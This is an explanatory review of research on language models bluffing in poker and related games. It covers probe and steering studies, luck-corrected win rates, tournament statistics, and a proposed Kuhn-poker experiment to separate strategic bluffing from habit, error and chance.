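### Do models work out what the opponent holds?

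Sobotka and colleagues studied internal states in poker itself, using their 20-card version of Kuhn poker. They looked for information about an opponent's card, which would help a model decide whether a bluff might work. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B, prompting them to reply with only an action.

The researchers trained their probes for the opponent's card on 1,300 hands, used 300 more to choose the probes' settings and kept 400 for the final test. For comparison, they gave the models the same information and asked which card the opponent was most likely to hold. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

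The probes were more accurate than the models' answers. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models form better beliefs about hidden cards than they put into words. They use "belief" to mean information about a hidden fact that a simple probe can recover from the model's internal state, whether or not the model uses it.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that some of the inference took place in the probes rather than in the models. The probes trained on more than a thousand hands labeled with the correct card, so they could learn what these particular players tended to bet with each card. The models had to answer without such examples.

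Sobotka and colleagues tested for this by training a similar predictor on the game information in the prompt instead of the model's internal state. For two of the three hidden facts they tried, the predictor did no better than chance while the probes did well, which suggests that the models had computed something beyond the information in the prompt. They ran this test only in matrix games, such as matching pennies, in which two players choose an action at the same time and a table gives the payoffs, so nobody has ruled out the alternative explanation for the poker result.

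The models also became worse at revising their beliefs as a hand went on. Suppose an opponent would bet 10 chips 40% of the time with a 20 and 10% of the time with a 5. After seeing that bet, an observer should consider a 20 four times as likely, relative to a 5, as before. In general, for any two cards x and y,

**new odds of x against y = old odds × P(bet | x) / P(bet | y).**

Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely changes in the models' beliefs followed this rule, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect score. They took the betting probabilities from the opposing model. By the third turn, the correlation for the internal beliefs had fallen to less than half its starting value. A model that plans a bluff over several rounds may therefore start with a reasonable estimate of the opponent's hand but fail to update it properly.

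### Do those beliefs affect the bet?

To test whether the models use these beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues altered the internal states directly, a technique called steering. In poker, they pushed a model's internal state in the direction the probe associated with a higher opposing card. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to its choices when the opponent really had a higher card. If steering had no effect, this would happen about half the time.

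In the matrix games, steering moved the choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials. In poker, the figure for gpt-oss-20B was about 50%, no better than chance. So even if gpt-oss-20B had useful information about its opponent's card, this experiment provides no evidence that the information influenced its bets.

The result doesn't prove that the model ignored the information. The probe may have found a direction that reveals the opponent's card but isn't the one the model uses to choose its bet. The comparison is also imperfect. An opponent who really has a higher card will often bet differently, so the model would be responding to different bets as well as a different belief, while steering changes only the belief.

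The most striking results of the study come from matrix games and don't apply directly to bluffing.

| Finding | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Probes identify hidden information more accurately than the models' answers do | Poker and matrix games |
| Belief updates get worse during play | Poker and matrix games |
| Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt doesn't reliably increase winnings | Poker and matrix games |
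| Acting on the probe's estimate would increase the payoff in about 95% of games | Matrix games only |
| Models favour an action because of the letter that labels it | Matrix games only |

The 95% figure shows that the models often failed to act on information they had. But in a matrix game, a player who knows how the opponent is likely to play can find the best action by comparing two averages. This calculation would be much harder in poker, even for a player who knew the opponent's card, because the value of a bluff also depends on whether the opponent would fold that card and on what might happen in later rounds.

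Models that reason before answering may use their beliefs better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning first, gave more accurate answers about hidden information in almost all of the games. In matrix games, they also mostly avoided the bias towards particular letters. The researchers couldn't examine the internal states of these two models. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that stating its beliefs before acting helps a model, which would also make its written reasoning more informative about its choices.

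The poker experiments used probes to detect the opponent's card, not bluffs. A model can represent its opponent's hand as weak without betting for that reason. To train a probe for intentional bluffs, a researcher would need many bets made with weak hands, each reliably labeled as either planned or the result of a mistake or habit. Neither the cards nor the model's notes are enough on their own to determine those labels.

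## What do matches between models show, and how much of it is luck?

Most tournaments between language models have been too short to rank the players, and few have measured bluffing. Games against a near-equilibrium program give more reliable results, because researchers can subtract most of the luck. In the newest of these games, from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0, according to *PokerSkill*.

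There appear to be no published scores on this test for the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 families. They may do much better than the models already tested, since GPT-6 Astra almost never made a losing move in the small invented games of Shadarevian and colleagues.

### Results against a near-equilibrium program

Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 two-player hands of no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds, so a large loss in one hand did not affect the next. The models had no equity calculator or other tools. Results are in big blinds won or lost per hundred hands, the usual unit for poker win rates, and strong professionals win about five per hundred.

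*PokerSkill* used the same opponent and at least 5,000 hands per player. It also tested models that had help from a program. The program reads the cards and the betting, looks up advice written by expert players, and gives the model a short list of reasonable actions. As a control, the program also played without a language model, always taking the first action on its list.

| Player | Result after subtracting luck | Standard error | Chips actually won |
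|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 | 2.1 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | 2.5 | not reported |
| Expert rules, no model | −13.2 | 1.9 | not reported |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | 2.8 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
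| Always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |

A player who always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 75 big blinds per hundred hands. A program that always folded lost only 65 against GTO Wizard AI, mainly because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folded first. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, which came out less than three years after GPT-4, lost 16. That is close to the 19.4 lost by Slumbot, the program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018.

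The differences among the best models are too small to interpret. *PokerSkill* calls it a paradox that GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-5.3, and suggests that models that consider more factors may be worse at identifying which one matters. But the gap is 1.8 big blinds, with a standard error of about 4.8, so it may be due to chance. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.3 is also well within the range of chance.

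### How AIVAT subtracts luck

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead in chips against a program that is far better than they are, and GPT-5.3 would have placed sixth among the language models instead of first if they had been ranked by chips won. Provost and colleagues correct for luck with a method called AIVAT. Whenever chance decides something, AIVAT compares the value of the model's position after the event with its average value over everything that could have happened. It then subtracts the difference, which is due to luck, from the model's result.

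Suppose a model and its opponent have each put $100 into the pot and are all-in on the turn. The model wins with 33 of the 44 possible river cards, so it gains $50 on average. A good card brings it $100, which is $50 more than average, and a bad card costs it $100, which is $150 less than average. These differences from the average are luck, and subtracting them gives the model a score of $50 in both cases.

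The software can only estimate what most positions are worth. The right half of the table shows what happens if it wrongly values the position at +$80 after a good card and −$40 after a bad one.

| River card | Chance | Actual result | Luck, correct values | Score | Luck, wrong values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 75% | +$100 | +$50 | +$50 | +$30 | +$70 |
| Bad | 25% | −$100 | −$150 | +$50 | −$90 | −$10 |
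| **Average** | | **+$50** | **$0** | **+$50** | **$0** | **+$50** |

The average score is still $50. The software uses the true probability of each card, so the luck it subtracts averages zero however bad its estimates are, which is why statisticians call the method unbiased. Poor estimates only leave more luck in the scores. In this example, the wrong values still reduce the standard deviation from about $87 to $35.

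The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a match needs roughly a tenth as many hands. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands took 636 hours and cost $1,915. Without AIVAT, an equally precise result would have cost about $19,000.

AIVAT also corrects for luck in the opponent's decisions. GTO Wizard AI often chooses at random between calling and folding, with known probabilities. If a model bluffs and the program happens to fold, AIVAT credits the model with the average value of the two responses rather than the value of the fold. It also replaces the program's actual hand with an average over all the hands it could have held. The table shows how these steps turned GPT-5.4's profit into a loss.

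| GPT-5.4 | Big blinds per hundred hands |
|---|---|
| Chips actually won | +29.05 |
| Average against every hand the opponent could have held | +5.52 |
| Luck in the cards | −9.59 |
| Luck in the opponent's actions | −13.77 |
| **Result after subtracting luck** | **−17.84** |

The software can't correct for chance in the model's own choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them. That uncorrected chance and the imperfect estimates leave some uncertainty. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from about −25 to −11.

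### Why chip totals mislead

Organisers of a tournament between language models don't know any player's betting probabilities, so they could use AIVAT to correct for the cards but not for the opponents' actions. Most have only counted chips. *Poker Arena* is unusual in reporting how uncertain its totals are. Its seven models played 50 sessions of 20 hands, starting each session with $1,000.

Singla and colleagues used bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty in each model's total winnings. They drew 50 sessions at random from the 50 real ones, allowing repeats, and added up each model's winnings. They did this 10,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of each model's totals.

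| Model | Chips won or lost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15,730 | +6,720 to +26,351 |
| Grok 4 | +3,705 | −2,623 to +9,957 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −937 | −6,141 to +4,398 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1,060 | −7,730 to +5,945 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2,095 | −7,240 to +3,205 |
| Qwen3-max | −2,785 | −8,028 to +2,701 |
| Kimi K2 | −12,558 | −18,206 to −6,693 |

Claude was probably a winning player at this table, and Kimi was probably a losing one. Singla and colleagues call the four models ranked from DeepSeek down to Qwen a statistical tie, and Grok's interval overlaps all of theirs. DeepSeek finished ahead of Qwen by about $37 a session, but each model's result typically varied by about $390 between sessions. If the true difference were $37, it would take about 900 sessions to establish it with reasonable confidence.

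A few large pots decided much of the result, so the effective sample was much smaller than 1,000 hands. Claude made 62% of its profit in its five best sessions, and its median session brought in only $75. It won $3,475 in its best session. The decisive pot in that session came when GPT-5.4 went all-in before the flop and Claude won with A♥Q♥ without pairing either card. The blinds also rose from $5 and $10 to $50 and $100 during each session, so the last five hands counted for about ten times as much as the first five.

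A model that does well in one setting may do poorly in another. Grok 4 finished second in *Poker Arena* and had the highest bluffing score there, but against GTO Wizard AI it lost about as much as a program that folds every hand. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar results against GTO Wizard AI but very different results in *Poker Arena*. A style that wins chips from weak opponents can lose chips to a strong one, and the two tests also used different prompts and numbers of players.

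### What other tournaments recorded about bluffing

PokerBattle.ai, built by the developer Max Pavlov, ran for five days in October 2025. Nine models played at four tables at once, with blinds of $10 and $20. Each had a bankroll of $100,000 and bought in for $2,000 at a time (van der Hoeven, *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*). After 3,799 hands each, OpenAI's o3 had won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 $33,641 and Grok $28,796 (SweetSoftPillow, *AI Poker Tournament Results*).

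o3 finished $3,050 ahead of Claude, in second place. If o3 had lost just one of the $2,000 all-ins it won, it would have ended $4,000 worse off and behind Claude. The profits also depended heavily on one weak player. Meta's Llama 4 entered more than 60% of pots and lost its entire $100,000, almost exactly what the top three won between them. The other models responded by trying to play more hands against it. o3 won 48 big blinds per hundred hands, nearly ten times what a strong professional makes, which reflects the opposition and luck more than o3's skill.

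The organisers logged every action and the reasoning behind it, so the data for a study of bluffing exist, but the public has seen mainly commentary. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who once founded a language-model company, analysed the hands and found few deliberate bluffs. According to van der Hoeven's account of her analysis, many apparent bluffs came from models that had misread their cards or misjudged their equity. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* and tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament* also list bluffing among the models' weaknesses.

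Livschitz's explanation is plausible, since Provost and colleagues found misread hands in every model they tested. But van der Hoeven doesn't count the bets made with weak hands or the misread hands, so we can't tell whether errors explain most of the apparent bluffs or only the most memorable ones.

Livschitz also noticed that the models often called because they expected opponents to be bluffing. If that is right, it made sense to bluff rarely. For example, if only 10% of pot-sized bets are bluffs, calling with a hand that beats only bluffs loses 70% of the pot on average. Against players who make such calls, a model can do very well by betting its good hands and never bluffing.

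Vals AI did more to control for luck. Ten models first played 10,000 hands, using ten sets of shuffles with ten different seating orders for each. Seven more models joined later, which brought the total to 20,000 hands. Repetition was needed because the winner in one seating order went broke early in another with the same shuffles. Repeating the shuffles evens out the luck of the cards, but a model's result still depends on how its nine opponents happen to play them.

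Vals AI ranked the models with TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for multiplayer games. It uses the order in which players finish, so one enormous pot can't dominate the rating. GPT-5.2 came first with 1,132 points, and DeepSeek V3.2 had 1,090. With TrueSkill's standard settings, that gap means GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek in only about 57% of games. Vals AI published several statistics on playing style, but none on bluffing.

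Kaggle's Game Arena held a knockout tournament of two-player poker matches from 2 to 4 February 2026 between the top eight models on its poker leaderboard (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). A knockout is a poor way to measure skill because one unlucky match eliminates a model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 900,000 hands for the same platform, an average of 20,000 for each pair of models, and their results are far more informative.

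### Why aggression is not bluffing

Poker players describe style mainly with two statistics. One is the share of hands in which a player chooses to put money in before the flop, known as VPIP, for "voluntarily put money in pot". The other is the aggression factor:

**aggression factor = (bets + raises) / calls.**

In *Poker Arena*, VPIP ranged from 14.8% for Gemini to 32.0% for GPT-5.4, and the aggression factor ranged from 0.69 for Kimi to 3.34 for Grok. Neither statistic uses the player's cards, so neither can distinguish a bluff from a value bet.

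| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets with strong hands | 60 | 40 |
| Bluffs | 0 | 20 |
| Calls | 20 | 60 |
| Aggression factor | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Player A's aggression factor is three times Player B's, but Player A never bluffs. A third of Player B's bets are bluffs, which would be the equilibrium share for pot-sized bets on the river, but Player B also calls often, which lowers its aggression factor. Grok is more like Player A than its reputation suggests. It had the highest aggression factor in *Poker Arena*, but only six of its bets and raises counted as bluffs.

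The aggression factor also depends on the opponents. A player can call only when someone else bets, so the same player will seem more aggressive when opponents rarely bet.

Projects also calculate aggression in different ways. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), a hobby project unrelated to *Poker Arena*, adds checks to the calls in the formula. Vals AI uses the percentage of decisions after the flop that are bets or raises. If Player A also checked 100 times, their aggression would be 3.0 by the first formula, 0.5 by Ohanian's and 33% by Vals AI's.

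Some published figures are also doubtful. Singla and colleagues report a VPIP for Gemini of 14.8% overall, but their figures for individual table positions range from 26% to 71%. An average can't be lower than every number in it, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or calculated differently.

In Ohanian's 15,000 two-player hands, the more aggressive models did not always win more chips. GPT-5.2 had the lowest aggression of the six models, at 0.85, and won the most chips. DeepSeek, at 7.16, won 64% of its hands, more than any other model, but lost the most chips. A player can get this result by betting so often that opponents give up many small pots, then losing large pots when opponents have good hands. Ohanian thinks DeepSeek lost chips because it rarely folded. Both explanations could be true, and the published statistics aren't enough to tell how many of DeepSeek's bets were bluffs.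 Ohanian also gives no margins of error, and each pair of models played only 1,000 hands.

A low win rate at showdown, which Vals AI suggests may be a sign of bluffing, is weak evidence of it because a successful bluff never reaches showdown. Llama 4 Maverick won very few of its showdowns in Vals AI's benchmark, but it also bet very little, so it probably lost by calling with bad hands.

### What the success rate of bluffs measures

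In Ohanian's matches, a bluff's success rate depended strongly on the opponent. Gemini and Mistral folded to 62% of raises, and DeepSeek to only 31%. Suppose a player raises with a worthless hand, risking as much as there is to win. If the opponents fold at their usual rates, this bluff succeeds twice as often against Gemini as against DeepSeek. For every $100 at risk, the same bluff gains an average of $24 against Gemini and loses an average of $38 against DeepSeek.

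Bluffs also work less often against more opponents, because every opponent has to fold. If each opponent folds 60% of the time, a bluff works 60% of the time against one of them and about 22% of the time against three. Success rates from a ten-seat game and a two-player match are therefore not comparable.

A higher success rate is also not always better, because larger bluffs have to succeed more often to break even. At equilibrium on the river, a model that usually bets large will therefore have a higher success rate than one that usually bets small, without earning any more from its bluffs. A model whose bluffs nearly always work may be bluffing too rarely, since its opponents have learned to fold when it bets.

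A more useful measure is the difference between how often opponents fold to a model's bluffs and how often they fold to its value bets, in the same spots and at the same sizes. Opponents' general willingness to fold affects both rates equally, so it cancels out. If they fold to 50% of the value bets but 30% of the bluffs, they can probably tell from the model's play when it is more likely to be bluffing. A small difference can also arise because the model's cards make some opposing hands less likely.

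### What a win rate can tell about bluffing

A model's win rate against a near-equilibrium program puts an upper limit on how much the model lost through bad bluffs. No player can gain from an equilibrium opponent on average, so a model can't win back what it loses through mistakes. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands, which is the total for all its errors against this opponent. If a bad bluff loses five big blinds on average, GPT-5.5 can't have made more than two or three per hundred hands, apart from sampling error.

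This win rate doesn't show which mistakes caused a loss. A model could lose the same 13 big blinds by bluffing with the wrong hands, calling too much or failing to bet its best hands. Frequency mistakes, such as bluffing too rarely, don't affect this win rate.

*PokerSkill* shows how hard it is to trace an improvement to bluffing. With the expert rules, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds. The rules include advice on bluffing, such as bluffing on the river with hands that can't win a showdown and that contain a card the opponent would need for a strong hand. But they also cover which hands to play before the flop and when to call, and the program prevents many misread hands by reading the cards for the model. The researchers did not test the bluffing advice separately.

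The control program, which used no language model, lost 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands, the same as GPT-5.5 playing on its own. The program follows a fixed list and doesn't track what its opponent believes, so a model's win rate can't show whether it bluffs to mislead.

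## What experiment would separate strategy from habit, error and chance?

A researcher can replay one decision many times, changing only the model's cards, and then change how much a bluff could gain. A model that bluffs strategically should stop when a bluff can't work and bluff more when its opponent folds too often. Researchers have tried several parts of this experiment, but no published study appears to have run all of it on language models in poker, so the design that follows is a proposal.

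### A decision with known answers

Kuhn poker is a good place to start because the researcher can calculate the right play exactly. In the proposed test, the opponent always checks first, and the model can check or bet one chip into a pot of two. Only the model's card changes between prompts, and every query starts a new conversation. At equilibrium, the model would bet every king, no queens and a third of its jacks.

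In hold'em, the researcher can take a river decision from a log and replace the hole cards with a strong, middling or weak hand. The prompt must not include anything the model wrote about its original cards, such as the notes that *Poker Arena* repeats back to its players. The earlier betting should also be plausible with each new hand, and a solver has to supply the expected rates.

The model should name its cards and its best hand before it acts, so the researcher can exclude bets based on misread hands. It should do this in the same reply as the bet, because it could read the cards correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the next. Naming the cards might make the model play more carefully, so the researcher should run some queries without this step and compare the betting rates.

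### Changing the reason to bluff

The table shows what a strategic bluffer should do with a jack as the conditions change.

| Condition | Bets with a jack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good opponent, one-chip bet | 33% at equilibrium | An opponent with a queen is indifferent between calling and folding |
| Opponent calls every bet | 0% | A bluff loses one chip more than a check |
| Opponent folds everything except a king | 100% | A bluff earns half a chip more than a check, on average |
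| Opponent can see the model's card | 0% | Any queen or king will call |
| Good opponent, half-chip bet | 20% at equilibrium | A smaller bet gives the caller better odds |
| Good opponent, bet of one and a half chips | 43% at equilibrium | A larger bet gives the caller worse odds |

If the bet is B chips, the equilibrium rate for the jack is

**B / (2 + B).**

The most informative conditions are those where the best bluffing rate is 0% or 100%. A model that keeps bluffing an opponent who calls every bet loses chips, whereas bluffing at the wrong rate against an equilibrium opponent doesn't lower its expected winnings.

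The other explanations for a bet with a weak card predict different results. A player who bets at random, or always bets after a check, will bet jacks equally often in all six conditions. A model that mistakes its jack for a strong card will bet even against someone who always calls, whereas a bluffer has no reason to, since a bluff works only if the opponent folds.

Kings serve as a control. Against an opponent who calls everything, the model should stop betting jacks but keep betting kings. If it stops betting both, it has probably become more cautious in general.

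Letting the opponent see the model's card is a stricter test than having the opponent always call. Poker writers often advise against bluffing players who never fold, so a model could pass the always-call test by repeating familiar advice. They have much less reason to discuss games where one player's cards are face up. With the model's card exposed, the opponent can still fold, but the model can no longer hide what it holds.

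The researcher can describe the opponent's style in the prompt to test whether the model uses that information. Showing the model a record of the opponent's past hands instead also tests whether it can work out the style itself. *AlphaExploitem* includes Kuhn opponents that act with fixed probabilities. One of them folds to every bet, even with a king, so a model facing it should bet queens as well as jacks.

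Asking the model how likely the opponent is to fold would also help. A bluff with a jack needs to succeed a third of the time to do as well as a check. If the model bets when its estimate is well above a third and checks when it is well below, its betting is at least consistent with strategy. The researcher can then state a different folding rate in the prompt to test whether the estimate influences the bet.

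### Rewording the prompt to expose habits

A model's choice may depend on details that make no difference to the game. The researcher should therefore repeat every condition with the actions listed in the opposite order, with different labels, and without words such as "poker" and "bluff". Numbers can replace the jack, queen and king. A model that is playing strategically should play the same way after all of these changes.

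Foster measured these effects in matching pennies by testing 12 versions of each prompt, using different letters for the actions and listing them in both orders. When Qwen3.8 answered without reasoning, it chose an action 29 percentage points less often if the action was labeled J instead of F. Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, chose an action 48 points more often if it was labeled Z instead of W. A poker researcher who always used J for "bet" might mistake the letter's effect for caution.

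The language of the prompt matters too. In *Skill Issue*, Gemma bet the queen 41.6% of the time in Malay and 63.3% in Hebrew, although native speakers had checked the translations. Asking the model to reason in a different language can help locate the cause. Gemma's results in Kuhn poker were worst in Chinese and best in Spanish, and having it reason in French while playing in Chinese closed about half of the gap. That gap was small, but in other games, reasoning in English closed as much as 89% of the corresponding gap.

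Memorised strategy is harder to rule out, because models have probably read about Kuhn poker and hold'em during training. Imran, who studied language models playing the bluffing game Coup, raises the same problem and suggests inventing a new game. The program that Shadarevian and colleagues wrote to generate betting games could supply one. If a model changes its bluffing sensibly in a game it has never seen, it can't be recalling advice about that game, though it may still be applying general advice about bluffing.

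### Four players that show why one measure isn't enough

Suppose four artificial players each act second in Kuhn poker, against an opponent who always checks first. The opponent knows each player's strategy and responds to every bet in the best way. Leakage is how much a player's checks and bets reveal about its card, measured in bits.

| Player | Bets made with the jack | Leakage | Chips won per hand |
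|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip: bets any card half the time | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Honest: bets only the king | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Always bluffs: bets every jack and king | 1/2 | 0.92 | −1/6 |
| Equilibrium: bets every king and a third of jacks | 1/4 | 0.69 | +1/18 |

The coin-flip player's bets reveal nothing about its card, because it is equally likely to bet with any card. But the opponent can fold jacks and call with queens and kings. On average, each bet then wins one chip against a jack, breaks even against a queen and loses two chips against a king. Overall, the player loses an average of a third of a chip per bet, and it bets half the time.

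The honest player bets only with a king, so the opponent folds to every bet. The honest player wins one chip with the king, loses one with the jack and breaks even with the queen.

The player who always bluffs reveals exactly as much about their card as the honest player, because a check shows a queen and a bet rules one out. The opponent calls with every queen and king, so each bluff with a jack loses an extra chip. The player has a jack in a third of hands, so bluffing loses an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand. Betting kings wins back only 1/6 of a chip per hand, because those bets win an extra chip only when the opponent calls with a queen.

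The equilibrium player bluffs a third as often, so its bluffs lose 1/9 of a chip while its kings still earn 1/6, for a net gain of 1/18. If the opponent folds queens instead, the kings earn nothing extra, but the bluffs earn 1/18.

The player who always bluffs can't be distinguished from the coin-flip player by winnings alone, or from the honest player by leakage alone. The share of bets made with the jack differs for all four players, but reliably telling the coin-flip player's 1/3 from the equilibrium share of 1/4 would take about 220 bets. A player can also match the equilibrium share without playing the equilibrium strategy. One who bets half of their jacks, half of their queens and every king has a share of 1/4 but loses 1/12 of a chip per hand.

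If j, q and k are the rates at which a player bets jacks, queens and kings, the winnings against the best reply are

**[min(j, k − 2j) − q] / 6.**

The smaller of the two bracketed terms applies because the opponent chooses whether to call with queens. The −q accounts for the half chip that each bet with a queen loses compared with a check.

We can put the average betting rates from *Skill Issue* into these formulas. The results are only illustrative, because those rates combine both seats and eight languages.

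| Model | Bets made with the jack | Leakage | Chips won per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 0.54 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 18% | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| Ministral 3 | 26% | 0.04 | −0.12 |

Ministral looks best by its share of bluffs and its leakage, but it would lose the most. Gemma and Qwen bluff at very different rates but would lose the same amount, mainly by betting queens.

The winnings in both tables assume an opponent who already knows the strategy. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) uses the same benchmark in Kuhn poker and calls this knowledge an "unfair advantage". The test should therefore also report winnings against the opponents the model faced.

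### How many queries the test needs

Suppose the researcher wants to tell a bluff rate of p₁ from a rate of p₂. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of queries per condition is approximately

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².**

For rates of 10% and 33%, this gives about 45 queries per condition. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small samples, needs about 55.

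Ten queries per condition would usually reveal a switch from always bluffing to never bluffing, but smaller differences need many more. Raising the bet from half a chip to one chip changes the equilibrium bluffing rate from 20% to 33%, and detecting that takes about 170 queries per condition. Comparing half a chip with one and a half chips takes about 60.

With six conditions, three cards and 60 queries for each combination, the test takes 1,080 queries. It would cost about $400 at about 38 cents per query, which is what Provost and colleagues paid per hand for GPT-5.4.

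These calculations treat each reply as an independent random choice, but a model that never mixes will give the same answer 60 times. In Foster's game with the larger prizes, Gemma 4 made the same choice in all 40 replies to each of 65 of the 72 prompt versions. Asking 12 versions of a prompt five times each is therefore better than asking one version 60 times. The researcher should also estimate the uncertainty by comparing versions rather than single replies.

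A researcher who queries a model repeatedly in one spot also learns little about how it plays in others. Suppose a model always bluffs in a third of river spots and never in the rest. After 1,000 queries in one spot, the researcher will estimate its bluff rate at 0% or 100%. With 100 queries in each of ten randomly chosen spots, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, and with ten queries in each of 100 spots it is about 5. It is therefore best to measure how often a model bluffs with a few queries in each of many spots, though many queries in one spot are better for testing whether it mixes.

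### Experiments that varied the opponent

Several researchers have tested language models against different kinds of opponents but mostly measured winnings. Lin, Dai and colleagues replayed the same 50 deals with the seats swapped, against four different algorithms, and counted chips. Şalk (2025), in *Evaluating performance of large language models in bluff-based card games*, tested GPT-4o in a version of the card game Bluff against players that acted at random, followed rules, or learned from earlier games.

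Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used opponents much like those in the proposed test. Their language model played 60 games of Leduc hold'em against each of six types of opponent, including a "calling station", who rarely folds, and a "nit". Without help, it won an average of 0.78 chips per game. It won 0.93 when the researchers added an estimate of the opponent's style to the prompt, and 1.14 with their full method, which also supplied an equilibrium strategy and lessons from earlier hands.

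These gains may be partly luck. If game results typically vary by about four chips, the difference between 0.78 and 1.14 has a standard error of about 0.3. Most opponents were language models following a described playing style, so the calling station may sometimes have folded. An opponent programmed with fixed probabilities would make a cleaner test.

Chen and colleagues also found that a model's estimate of its opponent's next move could range from 10% to 90% even when the situation had not changed. Such unstable estimates could make strategic bluffing look random, which is another reason to record the model's estimate with every bet.

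In a simpler experiment, *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) adds two players to tables of six language models, one who always goes all-in and one who always folds. It reports that the models changed which hands they chose to play with these players at the table. This is evidence that the models respond to opponents, but a model can enter fewer pots without bluffing less.

A model's opponent can also affect whether it mixes its play. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that strong models stopped randomising against weaker opponents and instead exploited those opponents' predictable play. A researcher who tested mixing only against weak opponents could therefore mistake sensible exploitation for an inability to mix.

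In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI models played a small version of Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden numbers. The models calculated probabilities and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. Like the honest player in Kuhn poker, they made bids that were closely related to what they held, which helped the next player. A useful test would be to tell them that the next player always believes them and see whether they start to bluff.

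### Experiments that changed beliefs or incentives

The published experiment closest to the proposed test changed only a model's guess about its opponent. *EpiAgent* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a five-round version of Kuhn poker in which each player had one of four secret betting styles. The trained model first guessed the opponent's style and then chose an action. The researchers replaced that guess with either a random style or the true one, without changing the model.

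| Style given to the model | Average reward, first seat | Average reward, second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own guess | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| True style | 0.232 | 0.195 |

In both seats, rewards rose with the quality of the information, which suggests that the model's beliefs influenced its play. Steering had failed to show this link in poker. But *EpiAgent* reports the model's rewards, not how it bet with each card, so the improvement could have come from better calls instead of better bluffs. The opponent was also an untrained model, of a kind that made illegal moves in about 23% of games. An illegal move ended the game immediately.

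Singla and colleagues changed the models' memory of earlier sessions, including their notes on opponents. With these memories, GPT-5.4 won about $115 more per session and Kimi won about $109 less. Neither difference was statistically significant, with only ten pairs of sessions for each model.

Foster changed the incentives by raising the matching player's prize for one option. At equilibrium, the opposing player's rate of choosing that option falls from 50% to 25% when the prize doubles and to 12.5% when it quadruples. GPT-6 Luna's rate fell too, but only to 34% and then 23%. Nemotron's rate stayed at about 47% in both cases because the model nearly always chose the option listed first.

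A similar test would work in poker. The researcher could offer the model a bonus chip, paid by the house, whenever a bluff with a jack succeeds, and tell both players about it. At equilibrium, the model should still bet a third of its jacks, because the bonus doesn't change the caller's odds, but the opponent should call more often with queens. The models in matching pennies favored the moves that could win them larger prizes, so they might well bluff too much here.

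In Coup, players claim to hold cards that allow special actions, and anyone can challenge a claim. Imran ran 53 games between six models, with and without public discussion. Bluffs were 7.4% more likely to go unchallenged without discussion, although removing it did not consistently change how often the models bluffed. The rate of unchallenged bluffs again measures the opponents' responses more than the bluffers' intentions.

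Changing the incentives can help test a model's stated reasons for bluffing. In a note from one of these games, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave two reasons for claiming a card it didn't have: its opponent would risk elimination by challenging, and Gemini would lose a card anyway if it did nothing. A researcher could replay the decision with an opponent who has two cards left and so can survive a failed challenge. If Gemini still made the false claim, the opponent's risk of elimination was probably not essential to its decision.

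Telling a model to behave differently is a weaker test than changing its incentives, because the model may be unable to follow the instruction. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) told models to hide more or less information in The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. The instructions changed the models' internal states but weren't enough to make them play well. A model that keeps bluffing after being told to stop may therefore have understood the instruction but been unable to follow it.

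Researchers could run a rough version of the opponent test on existing records. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have released full records of their two-player hold'em games, in which the prompt told models to exploit their opponents' weaknesses. When the small blind raised, Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind 44% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 8%. A strategic bluffer in the small blind should learn to raise more weak hands against Gemini than against GPT-5.2, and the difference should grow over each 100-hand match. This comparison could not replace a controlled test, because the two opponents also play later rounds differently.
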